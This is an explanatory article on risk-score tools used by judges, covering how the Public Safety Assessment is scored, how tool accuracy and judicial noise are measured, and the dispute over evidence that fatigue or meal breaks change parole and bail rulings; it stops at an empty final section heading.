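# Algorithmic Decision Support for Judges: Anchoring, Automation Bias and Fatigue

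## What decision-support tools tell a judge, and how inconsistency is measured

A decision-support tool gives a person a score, a recommendation or a draft, and leaves the decision to them. In criminal courts the usual product is a risk score, a number or category computed from recorded facts that estimates how likely someone is to miss court or be arrested again. Judges receive these scores when they decide whether to release someone before trial, and again at sentencing. Parole boards use them too. Most of the research comes from the United States. *Pretrial Assessment Tools* (2023), a research summary from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which helps courts adopt these tools, reports that close to two-thirds of the US jurisdictions in a 2019 survey had a pretrial tool.

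Courts hope these tools will improve prediction and make rulings more consistent. Two judges with the same file may rule differently, and one judge may rule differently on another day, while a fixed formula returns the same number for that file every time. Establishing whether the formula's consistency carries over into the rulings is much harder.

### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a good example because its full scoring method is public. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it, and Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the researchers started with about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions and looked for the facts that best predicted three events during pretrial release: a failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence.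 They chose nine facts, each worth a few points, with more points for those more strongly linked to the event. According to *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's (2026) review of research on these tools, the points appear to be rounded results from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no event.

The inputs are deliberately narrow. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) allows staff to use only administrative records of adult cases, and nothing the person said in an interview. The manual also requires staff to add up the points with software, to avoid human error.

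Take an invented defendant. Police arrest a man of 22 for theft. He is awaiting trial on an earlier misdemeanour charge, he has one previous misdemeanour conviction, which brought him a fine, and he missed a hearing eight months ago. The points tables in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give him this result (a dash means that the fact does not count towards that score):

| Recorded fact | This defendant | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
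|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offence | No | – | – | 0 |
| Current violent offence and aged 20 or younger | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
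| Missed hearing in the past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed hearing before that | None | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Reported result** | | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No flag** |

As for the last row, failure-to-appear points can reach 7 and new-arrest points 13, so the software converts each total to a scale from 1 to 6. For violence, it instead raises a "violence flag" if the total is 4 or more.

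The PSA contains no advice about release, and each jurisdiction writes its own matrix to turn scores into suggested conditions. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a simplified version of the rule that Dane County, Wisconsin, used at the time of the study, though the matrix has since changed. If both six-point scores were below 5, the rule recommended a signature bond, a signed promise to return with no money down. Otherwise it recommended cash bail. A violence flag, a charge of serious violence or an extradition led to cash bail regardless of the scores. The man in the example has a 4 and a 5, so the recommendation is cash bail.

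If the police had arrested him a few weeks later, just after his twenty-third birthday, he would have lost the two points for age. His new-arrest total would have dropped to 5 and his scaled score to 4, and the recommendation would have been a signature bond. APPR's definition uses age at arrest, not age at the time of the alleged offence, so the recommendation would have depended on how quickly the police investigated.

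Or suppose he is still 22 but has pleaded guilty to the earlier misdemeanour and is awaiting sentence. Some jurisdictions treat a case as closed at the plea and others at the sentence, and APPR lets each follow its own practice. Where the plea counts, the pending charge becomes a second misdemeanour conviction, which adds no points beyond those for the first. His new-arrest total falls from 7 to 4, which again puts him on the lenient side of the cut-off. So the "recorded facts" depend partly on local judgement, and any rule with cut-offs produces cases like his. A judge can spot them because APPR requires every report to list the nine factors next to the three scores, but checking the factors takes time, and a first hearing often lasts only a few minutes.

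Two other tools appear often in this literature. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product from Equivant, formerly Northpointe. The company publishes little about how it works, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct it suggest something close to a weighted sum. Virginia's Nonviolent Risk Assessment (NVRA) is a points worksheet used at sentencing for people convicted of certain nonviolent felonies. A low total makes someone a candidate for a sentence other than prison.

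Most tools in use are simple weighted scores of the kind just worked through, so the common practice of discussing them as artificial intelligence is misleading. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi looked for machine-learning systems in actual use for this purpose and found only one, a system at the Pennsylvania parole board that combines the output of many decision trees. They explain that machine learning helps most with rich data such as images or text, whereas a criminal record comes down to a handful of variables, and that in simulations the newer methods do not reliably beat the old ones. The newer methods are also harder to explain to a defendant.

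### How accurate the scores are

The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of a risk score. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' Dane County data, 109 of 1,891 arrestees went on to new violent criminal activity. A tool that never flagged anyone would have been correct for 94 percent of the arrestees but useless for identifying those 109.

Researchers therefore mostly report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. The same measure can be used for missed court dates. Suppose two released defendants missed court, with scores of 5 and 3, and three others turned up, with scores of 4, 2 and 1. There are six ways to pair someone who missed court with someone who turned up. The person who missed court has the higher score in every pair except 3 and 4, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.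 Random scores would give an average AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 across 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no tool developer among the authors. Smaller studies and those co-written by a tool's developer tended to report better performance.

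These ranges overlap almost completely, but Desmarais and colleagues call the validity they found "good to excellent" while Fazel and colleagues call theirs "poor to moderate". The adjectives have no agreed scale, and Fazel and colleagues declined to apply one because the published benchmarks contradict each other. The AUC itself is a safer guide. At an AUC of 0.70, the score puts roughly three pairs in ten in the wrong order.

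Coverage is also patchy, even for well-known tools. Only one of those 16 larger studies was of COMPAS, and Fazel and colleagues found no eligible validation study of any size for the NVRA.

AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk, so a tool could double everyone's estimated risk and keep the same AUC. It also matters to a judge whether a stated risk of 20 percent means that about 20 in 100 such people reoffend. This property is called calibration, and only two of the 36 studies in Fazel and colleagues' full review reported it. Both concerned Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending. The tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there turned out to be in one study and 1.3 times as many in the other, though the second estimate's margin of error included perfect calibration.

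Where "high risk" should begin is a value judgment that no accuracy figure can settle. A lower threshold flags more people who would reoffend, but also more who would not. Whoever writes a county's matrix decides how many needless detentions are worth accepting to prevent one crime.

### What the judge knows and the tool does not

A judge and a prediction tool work from different material, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe with three symbols. *X* stands for the recorded facts, such as age, charges and criminal history. *U* stands for relevant facts that only the judge observes, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. *ε* stands for influences that carry little or no information about the case, such as the judge's fatigue. The tool's prediction is a function of *X* alone, *f*(*X*), while the judge's is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*).

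A judge and a formula use different inputs, and they may also weigh the same criminal record differently, as may two judges. A ruling also involves more than prediction. At sentencing, a judge may properly consider deterrence or what the offender deserves, and a risk score has no bearing on either.

*U* and *ε* can be hard to separate in practice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count remorse as a relevant fact (*U*) and demeanour as a weak or irrelevant cue (*ε*), but in a courtroom the judge perceives both through the defendant's face and voice. Whether judges can tell them apart is an empirical question. It matters because a tool that pulls judges towards *f*(*X*) discards useful information if what they add is mostly *U*, but improves their decisions if it is mostly *ε*.

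The framework also separates three questions that public argument tends to run together:

1. Is the tool accurate?
2. Is the tool more accurate than the judge?
3. Does the judge decide better with the tool than without it?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. A tool can predict fairly well and still do no better than the judge, and a tool that outperforms the judge in a direct comparison can have no effect on rulings because the judge ignores it.

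The American dispute over pretrial scores shows how easily people slide between these questions. The Pretrial Justice Institute, once a supporter, called in 2020 for the abolition of all such tools and described their output as "very weak guesses about the future". Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, answer that the benchmark is unaided human judgement, since judges must estimate risk with or without a formula. Both could be right. An AUC of 0.65 is a weak guess, and a judge leafing through a file for a few minutes may guess worse. (Desmarais and her co-authors cite decades of studies in which statistics beat human forecasters. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, looking at criminal justice in particular, find the comparisons mixed and hard to do well, partly because nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have missed court.)

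APPR makes a different mistake. Its summary includes a heading about how actuarial tools can improve decision making, but most of the evidence under it shows that tools predict better than people, which bears on question 2. Answering question 3 requires comparing rulings made with the tool to rulings made without it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison in a randomised trial in Dane County and found little overall effect in preliminary data.

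Anchoring occurs when a number seen earlier shifts a later numerical judgement by more than the information in that number justifies. Automation bias means following an automated aid's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. An override is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. An override is not necessarily a mistake, and agreement is not necessarily a sign of automation bias. A judge who overrides may be using *U*, may be tired, or may think the crime warrants a harsher ruling than the risk does, and the court record will look the same in each case.

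### Bias, noise and how to measure them

Consistency needs its own vocabulary. Bias is the average of a set of errors: if judges on the whole sentence four months too long, the bias is four months. (Racial bias in the everyday sense is a case of this, an error that leans one way for one group.) Noise is unwanted variation in judgements of the same or equivalent cases. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, a book on inconsistent professional judgement, tie the two together. Square each error, take the average, and the result splits exactly:

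mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The noise splits again:

noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Level noise comes from some judges being harsher on average than others. Stable pattern noise comes from lasting differences in how judges react to particular kinds of case, as when a generally lenient judge is hard on fraud. Occasion noise comes from one judge deciding the same case differently at different times.

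In this invented example, a court has two judges. Each sentences the same burglar and the same fraudster twice, without remembering the first time. The table shows the sentences in months in prison, and we assume the correct sentence is known.

| | Burglary, 1st time | Burglary, 2nd time | Fraud, 1st time | Fraud, 2nd time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sentence | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Judge A | 41 | 45 | 29 | 25 |
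| Judge B | 27 | 23 | 19 | 23 |

- **Bias.** The eight sentences average 29 months and the correct ones average 25. The bias is 4, and its square is 16.
- **Level noise.** Judge A averages 35 months and Judge B 23. Each sits 6 months from the court's average, and 6² is 36.
- **Stable pattern noise.** The court averages 34 months for the burglary and 24 for the fraud. Judge A is 6 months harsher in general, so one would expect 40 and 30. A's actual averages are 43 and 27, which is 3 too many for burglary and 3 too few for fraud. Judge B departs by the same amounts in the opposite direction, and 3² is 9.
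- **Occasion noise.** Every single sentence lies 2 months from that judge's own average for that case, and 2² is 4.

The noise terms add up to 49, so the noise is 7 months. Adding the squared bias brings the total to 65, which is also the average of the eight squared errors.

Agreement between judges improves a court's sentencing only if the sentences they agree on are not too far from the correct ones. Suppose the court adopts a rule that both judges follow exactly, and the rule makes every sentence eight months too long. The noise disappears, but the mean squared error is now 8², or 64, almost what it was before.

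Nobody knows the correct sentence for a real case, so bias in this sense is very hard to measure. Noise is easier to measure, by giving several judges the same case. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) surveyed 208 US federal judges on the same 16 hypothetical cases, with a few facts about each offence and offender. In the essay *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, Kahneman and his co-authors (2021) report that two randomly chosen judges' sentences for the same case differed by more than 3.5 years on average, while the mean sentence was seven years. The judges agreed unanimously on prison in only three of the 16 cases, according to an interview with Sunstein for UChicago News.

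An average gap of 3.5 years is large. If sentences followed a bell curve, which real ones seldom do, it would mean noise of about 3.1 years, as the formula defines it. That figure combines several components. Because each judge ruled on each case only once, it is impossible to tell how much of the variation beyond general harshness comes from a judge's lasting quirks and how much from their mood that day. The defendants were also hypothetical, and Uhl, a doctoral researcher whose work the University of Cambridge describes, points out that such vignettes have little detail and no real stakes. He instead studied the Polish judicial examination, in which several hundred people sentence the same crime as part of a six-hour test.

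Actual cases have the opposite weakness, since no two are identical. Anderson, Kling and Stith therefore compared federal judges with similar caseloads, whose average sentences should match if they sentence consistently. In 1986–87, the expected gap between two typical judges was about 17 percent, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93, after the Federal Sentencing Guidelines had narrowed judges' discretion, it was about 11 percent, or 3.9 months.

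The 4.9-month and 3.5-year figures measure different things. The smaller figure is based on averages over whole caseloads, which capture mostly level noise, the differences in judges' overall severity. A judge who is severe on burglars and mild on fraudsters has an ordinary average, as does one who is harsh on Monday and lenient on Thursday. But a defendant is sentenced by one judge on one day, so all of these variations affect the sentence.

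Occasion noise is the hardest component to isolate. Measuring it directly requires comparing the same judge's decisions in equivalent cases at different times, but judges don't sentence the same person twice with no memory of the first decision. Researchers have instead used naturally occurring variation, such as the order of cases within a day. A famous study of parole rulings before and after meal breaks took this approach.

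## Whether fatigue and other non-legal factors change rulings

### The parole study

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that two Israeli parole boards made on 50 days over ten months. Eight judges presided, each sitting with a criminologist and a social worker. About 78 percent of the cases were requests for parole, and the rest were requests from people who wanted their terms changed, for example to remove a tracking device. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each.

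The judges took two meal breaks a day, a late-morning snack and lunch, which split the day into three sessions. They chose when to take each break. The snack began between 9:49 and 10:27 and lasted 38 minutes on average, while lunch began between 12:46 and 2:10 and averaged 57 minutes. The researchers recorded each case's position in its session and whether the board granted the request. They counted a postponement as a rejection because it leaves the prisoner's situation unchanged for the time being. Almost half of the rejections were postponements.

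At the start of a session, about 65 percent of rulings were favourable. The share fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65 percent after a break. The pattern persisted when the researchers controlled for the judge, the severity of the offence, time served, previous imprisonments and whether a rehabilitation programme was available. All eight judges ruled favourably more often at the start of a session than at the end.

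Few sessions lasted long enough to reach the latest positions, so the near-zero figure comes from a small number of cases. The difference between the first three cases in a session and the last three is less extreme, but still very large for a factor with no legal relevance. Among men who had a rehabilitation programme and no previous imprisonment, 52 to 63 percent succeeded in the first three positions, depending on how long they had served, and 9 to 27 percent in the last three. Some of these groups have fewer than 20 cases.

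Danziger and colleagues suggested decision fatigue as an explanation, meaning a drift towards easier or default choices as a person makes more decisions without rest. They drew on ego depletion, the theory that self-control and effortful choices use up a limited mental resource that rest, food or a better mood can restore. Keeping someone in prison is the default for a parole board, and it also seems to be less work. Unfavourable rulings averaged 5.2 minutes and 47 words in the written decision, compared with 7.4 minutes and 90 words for favourable ones.

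The study presents fatigue as a tentative explanation. It had no measure of the judges' mental state, and it couldn't separate the effects of rest and food because every break included a meal. When the analysis included both the number of cases already heard and the minutes elapsed, only the number of cases predicted rulings. That might mean that deciding cases is more tiring than just sitting in court, but it is weak evidence because the two measures rise together so closely.

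Any explanation based on fatigue also depends on the late cases being as strong as the early ones. According to Danziger and colleagues, the order of cases depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's attorney arrived. The attorneys waited in a room where they couldn't follow the rulings and left by a different door, so they couldn't learn that going first helped. The judge heard the details of a case only when the prisoner came in.

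### Prisoners without a lawyer

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) disputed this account in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, a short reply in the same journal. They interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a panel judge, and collected their own data. According to Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, they found that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last within each session. These prisoners made up about a third of all cases and succeeded 15 percent of the time, compared to 35 percent for prisoners with a lawyer. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their strongest cases first.

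This is a serious problem for the original study, but representation alone would explain only part of the drop in favourable rulings. If every early case had a lawyer, no late case did, and nothing else differed, the share of favourable rulings would fall from 35 percent to 15 percent. That is a drop of 20 points, compared with 65 in the original study. Explaining the rest requires assuming that lawyers sort their cases, which Weinshall-Margel and Shapard only suspected.

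Danziger and his co-authors replied that case order and meal breaks still predicted the rulings after they added legal representation to their regressions. They also said that lawyers with several clients were too rare to matter and that cases were not ordered by prison. Chatziathanasiou finds the reply inconclusive. The reply includes prison data for only five of the 50 days and, more importantly, doesn't report how much the effect shrank once the regressions included representation, even though an effect can lose half its size and remain statistically significant.

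### A judge who never gets tired

Because the judges could choose when to take breaks, the same results could occur even if none of them got tired. An invented example with round numbers shows how.

A hypothetical judge hears requests in random order. One request in three deserves to succeed, and she always decides correctly. A favourable ruling takes ten minutes, because she must write out her reasons, and an unfavourable one takes five. Each session lasts up to 20 minutes. She can tell from the thickness of the file how long the next case will take. If it won't fit in the time left, she takes her break early and starts the next session with that case.

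Follow 81 of these sessions, all starting with a new case. In the first position, 27 of the 81 rulings are favourable, and so are 27 of the 81 in the second. What happens in the third position depends on how much time is left:

- In 9 sessions she has granted two requests, and her time is up.
- In 36 sessions she has granted one request and refused one, which leaves five minutes. In 12 of these the next request deserves to succeed, so she puts it off. In the other 24 she hears the case and refuses it.
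- In 36 sessions she has refused two requests, which leaves ten minutes, enough for any case. She grants 12 requests and refuses 24.

That makes 12 favourable rulings out of 60. Only the 24 sessions that began with three refusals have time left for a fourth case. That time is just five minutes, so she hears the 16 weak requests and postpones the 8 strong ones.

The judge has now put off 20 cases, all of which deserve to succeed. Of the next 81 sessions, 20 open with one of these cases. The other 61 open with a new case, and about 20 of those deserve to succeed. About half of the opening rulings are therefore favourable.

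| Position in session | Rulings, first 81 sessions | Favourable | Share favourable | Share favourable, next 81 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 81 | 27 | 33% | 50% |
| Second | 81 | 27 | 33% | 33% |
| Third | 60 | 12 | 20% | 17% |
| Fourth | 16 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Every prisoner gets the ruling they would have got at any other time of day. The last column shows the pattern we would expect from a judge who tires and then recovers over lunch, but only because the strong cases have moved from the end of one session to the start of the next.

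Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated this idea with figures from the parole study by Danziger and his co-authors. He generated 10,000 cases in random order, made 36 percent of them favourable, gave favourable and unfavourable rulings the average durations reported in the study, and limited each session to 60 minutes. With five minutes left, only 12 percent of the favourable cases would still fit, compared to 46 percent of the unfavourable ones. Favourable cases would then make up about 13 percent of those the judge could still start, compared to 36 percent overall. The simulated share of favourable rulings fell from about 45 percent to almost zero over a session and recovered after the break.

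The simulation shows that a steep decline does not prove fatigue. It may not describe these judges, however, and Glöckner points out several differences between the simulated and real sessions. His simulated sessions start at 45 percent, while the real ones started at 65 percent. The real boards were also generous first thing in the morning, and they probably did not carry many cases over to another day and another panel.

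The biggest difficulty is that the judge in the example knows how long the next case will take, while Danziger and his co-authors say that their judges did not know the details of upcoming cases. The judges might have guessed the length from a thick file or a word from a clerk, but nobody has shown that they had such hints. Glöckner therefore also simulated a judge without foresight, who stops once a case runs over the limit, and the decline disappeared. It came back, at roughly 15 percentage points, when he made consecutive rulings resemble each other slightly and removed the last 5 percent of each session's cases to mimic the trimming behind the original graph.

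That trimming probably explains little of the real decline. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019) obtained the parole data for *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion* and redrew the graph to include every position with at least two cases. The share of favourable rulings still fell from about 60 percent to about zero. Glöckner estimates that time management could account for a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points, though the upper end assumes that judges have some idea of the upcoming cases.

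### Whether granting parole is more tiring than refusing it

Unlike the other critics, Daljord and colleagues accepted, for the sake of argument, that the order of cases was random, and asked whether the rulings fit Danziger and colleagues' theory. If granting parole takes more mental effort than refusing it, a judge who has just granted three requests should be more depleted than one who has just refused three, and less likely to grant the next.

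After the same number of cases, judges who had granted more paroles in a session were more likely to grant the next one, the opposite of what we would expect if granting parole were exhausting. In the main regression, each additional case in a session multiplied the odds of a favourable ruling by about 0.66, and each parole already granted in that session multiplied them by about 1.43. The odds for the next prisoner therefore fell by about a third after a refusal, but only by about 6% after a grant (0.66 × 1.43 ≈ 0.94).

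If judges tire at different rates, a regression that treats them all alike can produce this kind of result by accident. Daljord and colleagues therefore ran another version with a separate pattern for each judge. The link between past and present grants weakened, but it remained positive for five of the eight judges, and the only two clear results were positive. One judge's rulings fit all the predictions of the theory, while another's showed hardly any effect of case order. With about 140 rulings per judge, most of the individual estimates are too imprecise to support strong conclusions.

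The analysis counts against one theory of fatigue, but judges could still tire in some other way, for example by paying less attention and going with their first impression. The analysis also assumes that cases were heard in random order, which Weinshall-Margel and Shapard dispute. If similar cases came in clusters, perhaps because one lawyer had several strong clients, grants would tend to follow grants regardless of the judge's state of mind.

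The theory has also done poorly in laboratory tests. In a typical ego depletion experiment, some participants first do a task that demands self-control while others do an easier one, and then everyone does a second demanding task. Glöckner reports that a preregistered replication in 23 laboratories, with 2,142 participants, found a difference of *d* = 0.04, not significantly different from zero. *d* is the gap between two group averages, measured in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. A fall from 65 to 5 percent in favourable rulings corresponds to a *d* of 1.96.

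The psychologist Daniel Lakens thinks the size of the effect is reason enough to dismiss the parole study. If hunger affected people this much, he wrote, "our society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45" (Chatziathanasiou quotes him with approval). The failed replication removes the main independent reason to expect an effect anywhere near this large, although it doesn't show that people never get tired, and a morning of parole hearings is arguably more exhausting than a few minutes in a laboratory. The parole data are good evidence that favourable rulings clustered at the start of sessions, but poor evidence of what caused the pattern.

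### Courts where the judge does not choose the break

A fixed timetable would deal with much of this problem. *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) examines a large American city where judges had one. Lunch ran from 1:00 to 2:15, and judges on the evening shift had dinner from 9:15 to 10:15. The sample is also far larger, with 96,318 arraignments between 2010 and 2015 and 41 judges who had each handled at least 500. At an arraignment, the first hearing after an arrest, the judge either releases the defendant unconditionally or imposes a restriction, usually bail. Only about 7 percent of defendants with bail could pay it immediately. Cases came up roughly in order of arrest, and the judges generally knew nothing about them in advance.

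The raw figures resemble a smaller version of the pattern in the parole study. Release rates fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9:00 and 11:00 a.m. But the mix of cases also changed over the day, including the share of felonies and the kind of lawyer defendants had. Shroff and Vamvourellis adjusted for these and other differences by combining a model of when a case comes up with a model of how judges rule, a method that works if either model is right. The adjusted release rate fell by about 6 points between 10:00 a.m. and 1:00 p.m., and again by about 6 points between 6:00 and 9:15 p.m. It stayed flat in the sessions after lunch and after dinner.

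Meals made no detectable difference to release rates. The release rate was 0.5 percentage points higher in the half hour after lunch than in the half hour before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 3. This interval excludes a rebound as large as the one in the parole study.

The lunch comparison is the most convincing part of the study. Whether a case falls just before or just after 1:00 depends on things like transport, paperwork and the length of earlier hearings, and the cases on either side of the break look alike. The judges can't see which cases are coming and don't set the time of lunch, so they can't put off long cases, and Glöckner's mechanism can't be masking an effect here. The dinner comparison is weaker because some judges seem to have worked through the break.

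The two 6-point declines are harder to interpret. The adjustment included the type of defence lawyer, so the objection that Weinshall-Margel and Shapard raised against the parole study has less force here. But cases at 10:00 and 1:00 may differ in ways the court did not record. Fatigue also seems an unlikely explanation, because a decline appears in the morning but not at the end of the afternoon, after several more hours of work.

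Shroff and Vamvourellis also tested whether judges agree with prosecutors more often as they tire. In 39,157 cases, they found no rise in agreement over a session. Torres and Williams, who studied 284 bail cases from New Jersey, also found no sign that fatigue affected departures from prosecutors' recommendations. Shroff and Vamvourellis still believe that decision fatigue exists, because careful studies in other fields have found it, but they are more sceptical that depletion explains it.

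Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, report a larger effect in less serious cases. They collected traffic court records from Pulaski County, Arkansas, for 2019 and 2020. Most drivers had paid their tickets without a hearing, but about 16,500 charges reached a judge. The median arraignment the researchers observed lasted about a minute. Other things being equal, the dismissal rate at arraignments fell from around 30 percent at the start of a session to under 18 percent at the end. The researchers found no significant effect on fines or at trials.

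They suggest that fatigue matters more when decisions are quick and the stakes are low. The stakes are lower at arraignment because a driver whose charge survives can still contest it at trial. Their suggestion is plausible, but only about 1,800 charges went to trial, so a modest effect there could easily have gone unnoticed.

Sessions began at fixed times, and a judge gains almost nothing by postponing a one-minute hearing, so time management is an unlikely explanation. Hemrajani and Hobert also controlled for the judge, the type of offence, the number of charges, the plea and whether the driver had a lawyer. The judge heard cases in the order that clerks processed them that day, although court staff had told Hemrajani and Hobert that the order was random. If drivers who turn up early are also the ones who bring their paperwork, the strongest cases would come first. The controls would not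 account for this, and the study did not test for it. The study also cannot distinguish fatigue from a judge having a rough quota of dismissals in mind, as Hemrajani and Hobert acknowledge.

Taken at face value, the two studies suggest a decline of 6 points in one kind of court, only during certain hours, and 12 points in another. These figures compare the beginning of a session with the end, so the typical defendant loses less. Any gap that depends on the hour is unfair, and its average size doesn't matter to someone jailed because of it. But both declines are far smaller than they would be if prisoners could win only before lunch.

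### Telephone nurses

Nurses on a medical helpline, like arraignment judges, make one quick decision after another about strangers and have an obvious safe option, which for the nurses is to send the caller to someone else. Allan and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, studied about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on the Scottish NHS 24 helpline. According to a later summary of the study, the odds of a same-day referral rose by 5.5 percent with each call since a nurse's last break. If half of callers got a referral straight after a break, about 57 percent would get one five calls later. The total number of calls since the start of the shift made no significant difference.

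Andersson and colleagues (*Communications Psychology*, 2025) tested for decision fatigue in telephone triage nurses and found none. Their study was a registered report, a stricter procedure in which the journal reviews the hypotheses and planned analysis before anyone knows the results.

*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines decision fatigue as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of prolonged decision-making builds up. Many individual studies report a pattern like this. Shroff and Vamvourellis cite work in which clinicians ordered fewer cancer screenings and prescribed more unnecessary antibiotics as the day went on.

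A review of such studies can give a more favourable picture than a single registered report, even if both are sound, partly because "less effortful" is a flexible description. Doctors ordering fewer tests can be taken as a sign of fatigue, but so can doctors writing more prescriptions or nurses making more referrals. A researcher who sees the data first can nearly always find a reason why the more common late-day decision was the easy one. Andersson and colleagues had to commit to a definition in advance. Journals are also more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and a review can only summarise the studies that exist. Preregistering the review, as Maier and colleagues did, doesn't fix that.

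The difference between the review and the nurse study could also be real. The review covers many jobs, shift patterns and kinds of decision, and fatigue might affect some of them but not experienced nurses who follow a routine on the telephone. One null result in one service can't exclude that. It does show that repetitive professional decisions don't automatically produce fatigue, and it deserves more weight than any single study whose researchers chose their outcome after seeing the data. None of the court studies described here committed to an outcome in advance.

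### What the previous case does to the next one

Factors other than fatigue, such as a judge's previous decision, can also influence rulings. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision making under the gambler's fallacy*, found that US asylum judges were less likely to grant a claim if they had granted the previous one, and found the same pattern among loan officers and baseball umpires. They explain that people expect chance to even out too quickly. Someone who has seen four heads in a row feels that tails is due, and a judge who has just granted two claims may be more suspicious of the next, even though the claims are unrelated.

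The sequence effect on asylum rulings was at most about three percentage points, half the decline in the arraignment study and a quarter of the one in traffic court. Fatigue would disadvantage everyone who appears late in a session, whereas a sequence effect helps or harms an applicant depending on who went before. Much of it cancels out over a day, so a study that only compared grant rates by the hour could miss it completely. Daljord and colleagues observe that the parole data showed the reverse pattern, with grants making further grants more likely, so the effect is not universal among judges.

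Srinivasan found a different kind of carry-over, in which judges gave longer sentences in other cases after dealing with a murder. One might have expected the opposite, since a burglary should look mild next to a murder. The effect is measured in sentence length, so its size can't be compared directly with a change in release rates. Extra months in prison because of someone else's crime are at least as arbitrary as a refusal because of the time of day, and a lunch break would not obviously prevent this effect or the one in asylum cases.

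The literature also contains many claims that sleepiness, football results and the weather affect rulings. Chatziathanasiou warns that much of this work starts from an intuition or a wish for a striking result, and that the legal scholar Holger Spamann has repeatedly debunked such findings, in papers such as *No, Judges Are Not Influenced by Outdoor Temperature*. The evidence that judges' political views affect their rulings is much stronger than the evidence for factors such as hunger, at least for the highest courts.

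### The hungry judge as an argument for AI

By October 2021, Google Scholar listed 1,415 citations of the parole study. Chatziathanasiou, a legal scholar at the University of Münster, found it cited throughout the literature on AI in courts, usually in reply to worries about biased algorithms, because it makes software look good by comparison. The economist Jennifer Doleac, for example, argued in 2017 that the discussion of biased algorithms overlooks how biased people are, and mentioned judges whose decisions depend on whether they are hungry.

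Chatziathanasiou objects that the argument misstates the problem. Risk tools can bring new biases into a courtroom, and judges may trust them too much. To decide correctly, a legislature has to weigh those dangers against the actual faults of the present system. If Israel had handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of this study, it would have taken on new risks and might have fixed nothing. He also worries about public trust, which courts need in order to remain independent. Far-right politicians in Germany have already cited the hungry judge finding to demand harsher sentences for criminals and a "diet" of less money for judges.

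He is right that nobody should base a reform on the parole study, but he goes too far in concluding that the effect does not exist. The criticisms show that the study can't establish fatigue as the cause and that the reported effect is probably inflated. They don't show that the true effect is zero, and the traffic court results give some reason to think it may not be.

The best defense of the tools relies on differences between judges rather than on the hungry-judge study. In cases with identical recorded characteristics, Shroff and Vamvourellis found that judges' release rates had a standard deviation of almost 10 percentage points. If those rates follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen judges would differ by about 11 points on average, nearly twice the largest effect of the time of day in the same court. Older sentencing research, using both hypothetical cases and real caseloads, also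 found large differences between judges. Chatziathanasiou accepts that human bias may be a valid argument for decision aids, but objects to using the hungry-judge study as evidence for it.

The right remedy for inconsistent rulings depends on their cause. If judges were inconsistent mainly because they got tired, the obvious remedies would be shorter sessions and more breaks. Hemrajani and Hobert suggest limiting the hours judges spend judging, as the law already does for truck drivers. A risk score would be an odd choice, because the tired judge would still make the decision. Lasting differences between judges are a better reason to give them all the same reference point, although Shroff and Vamvourellis point out that guidelines and training could also provide one. Whether a score would reduce those differences depends on how far judges move towards it.

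## How a number shifts a legal judgement

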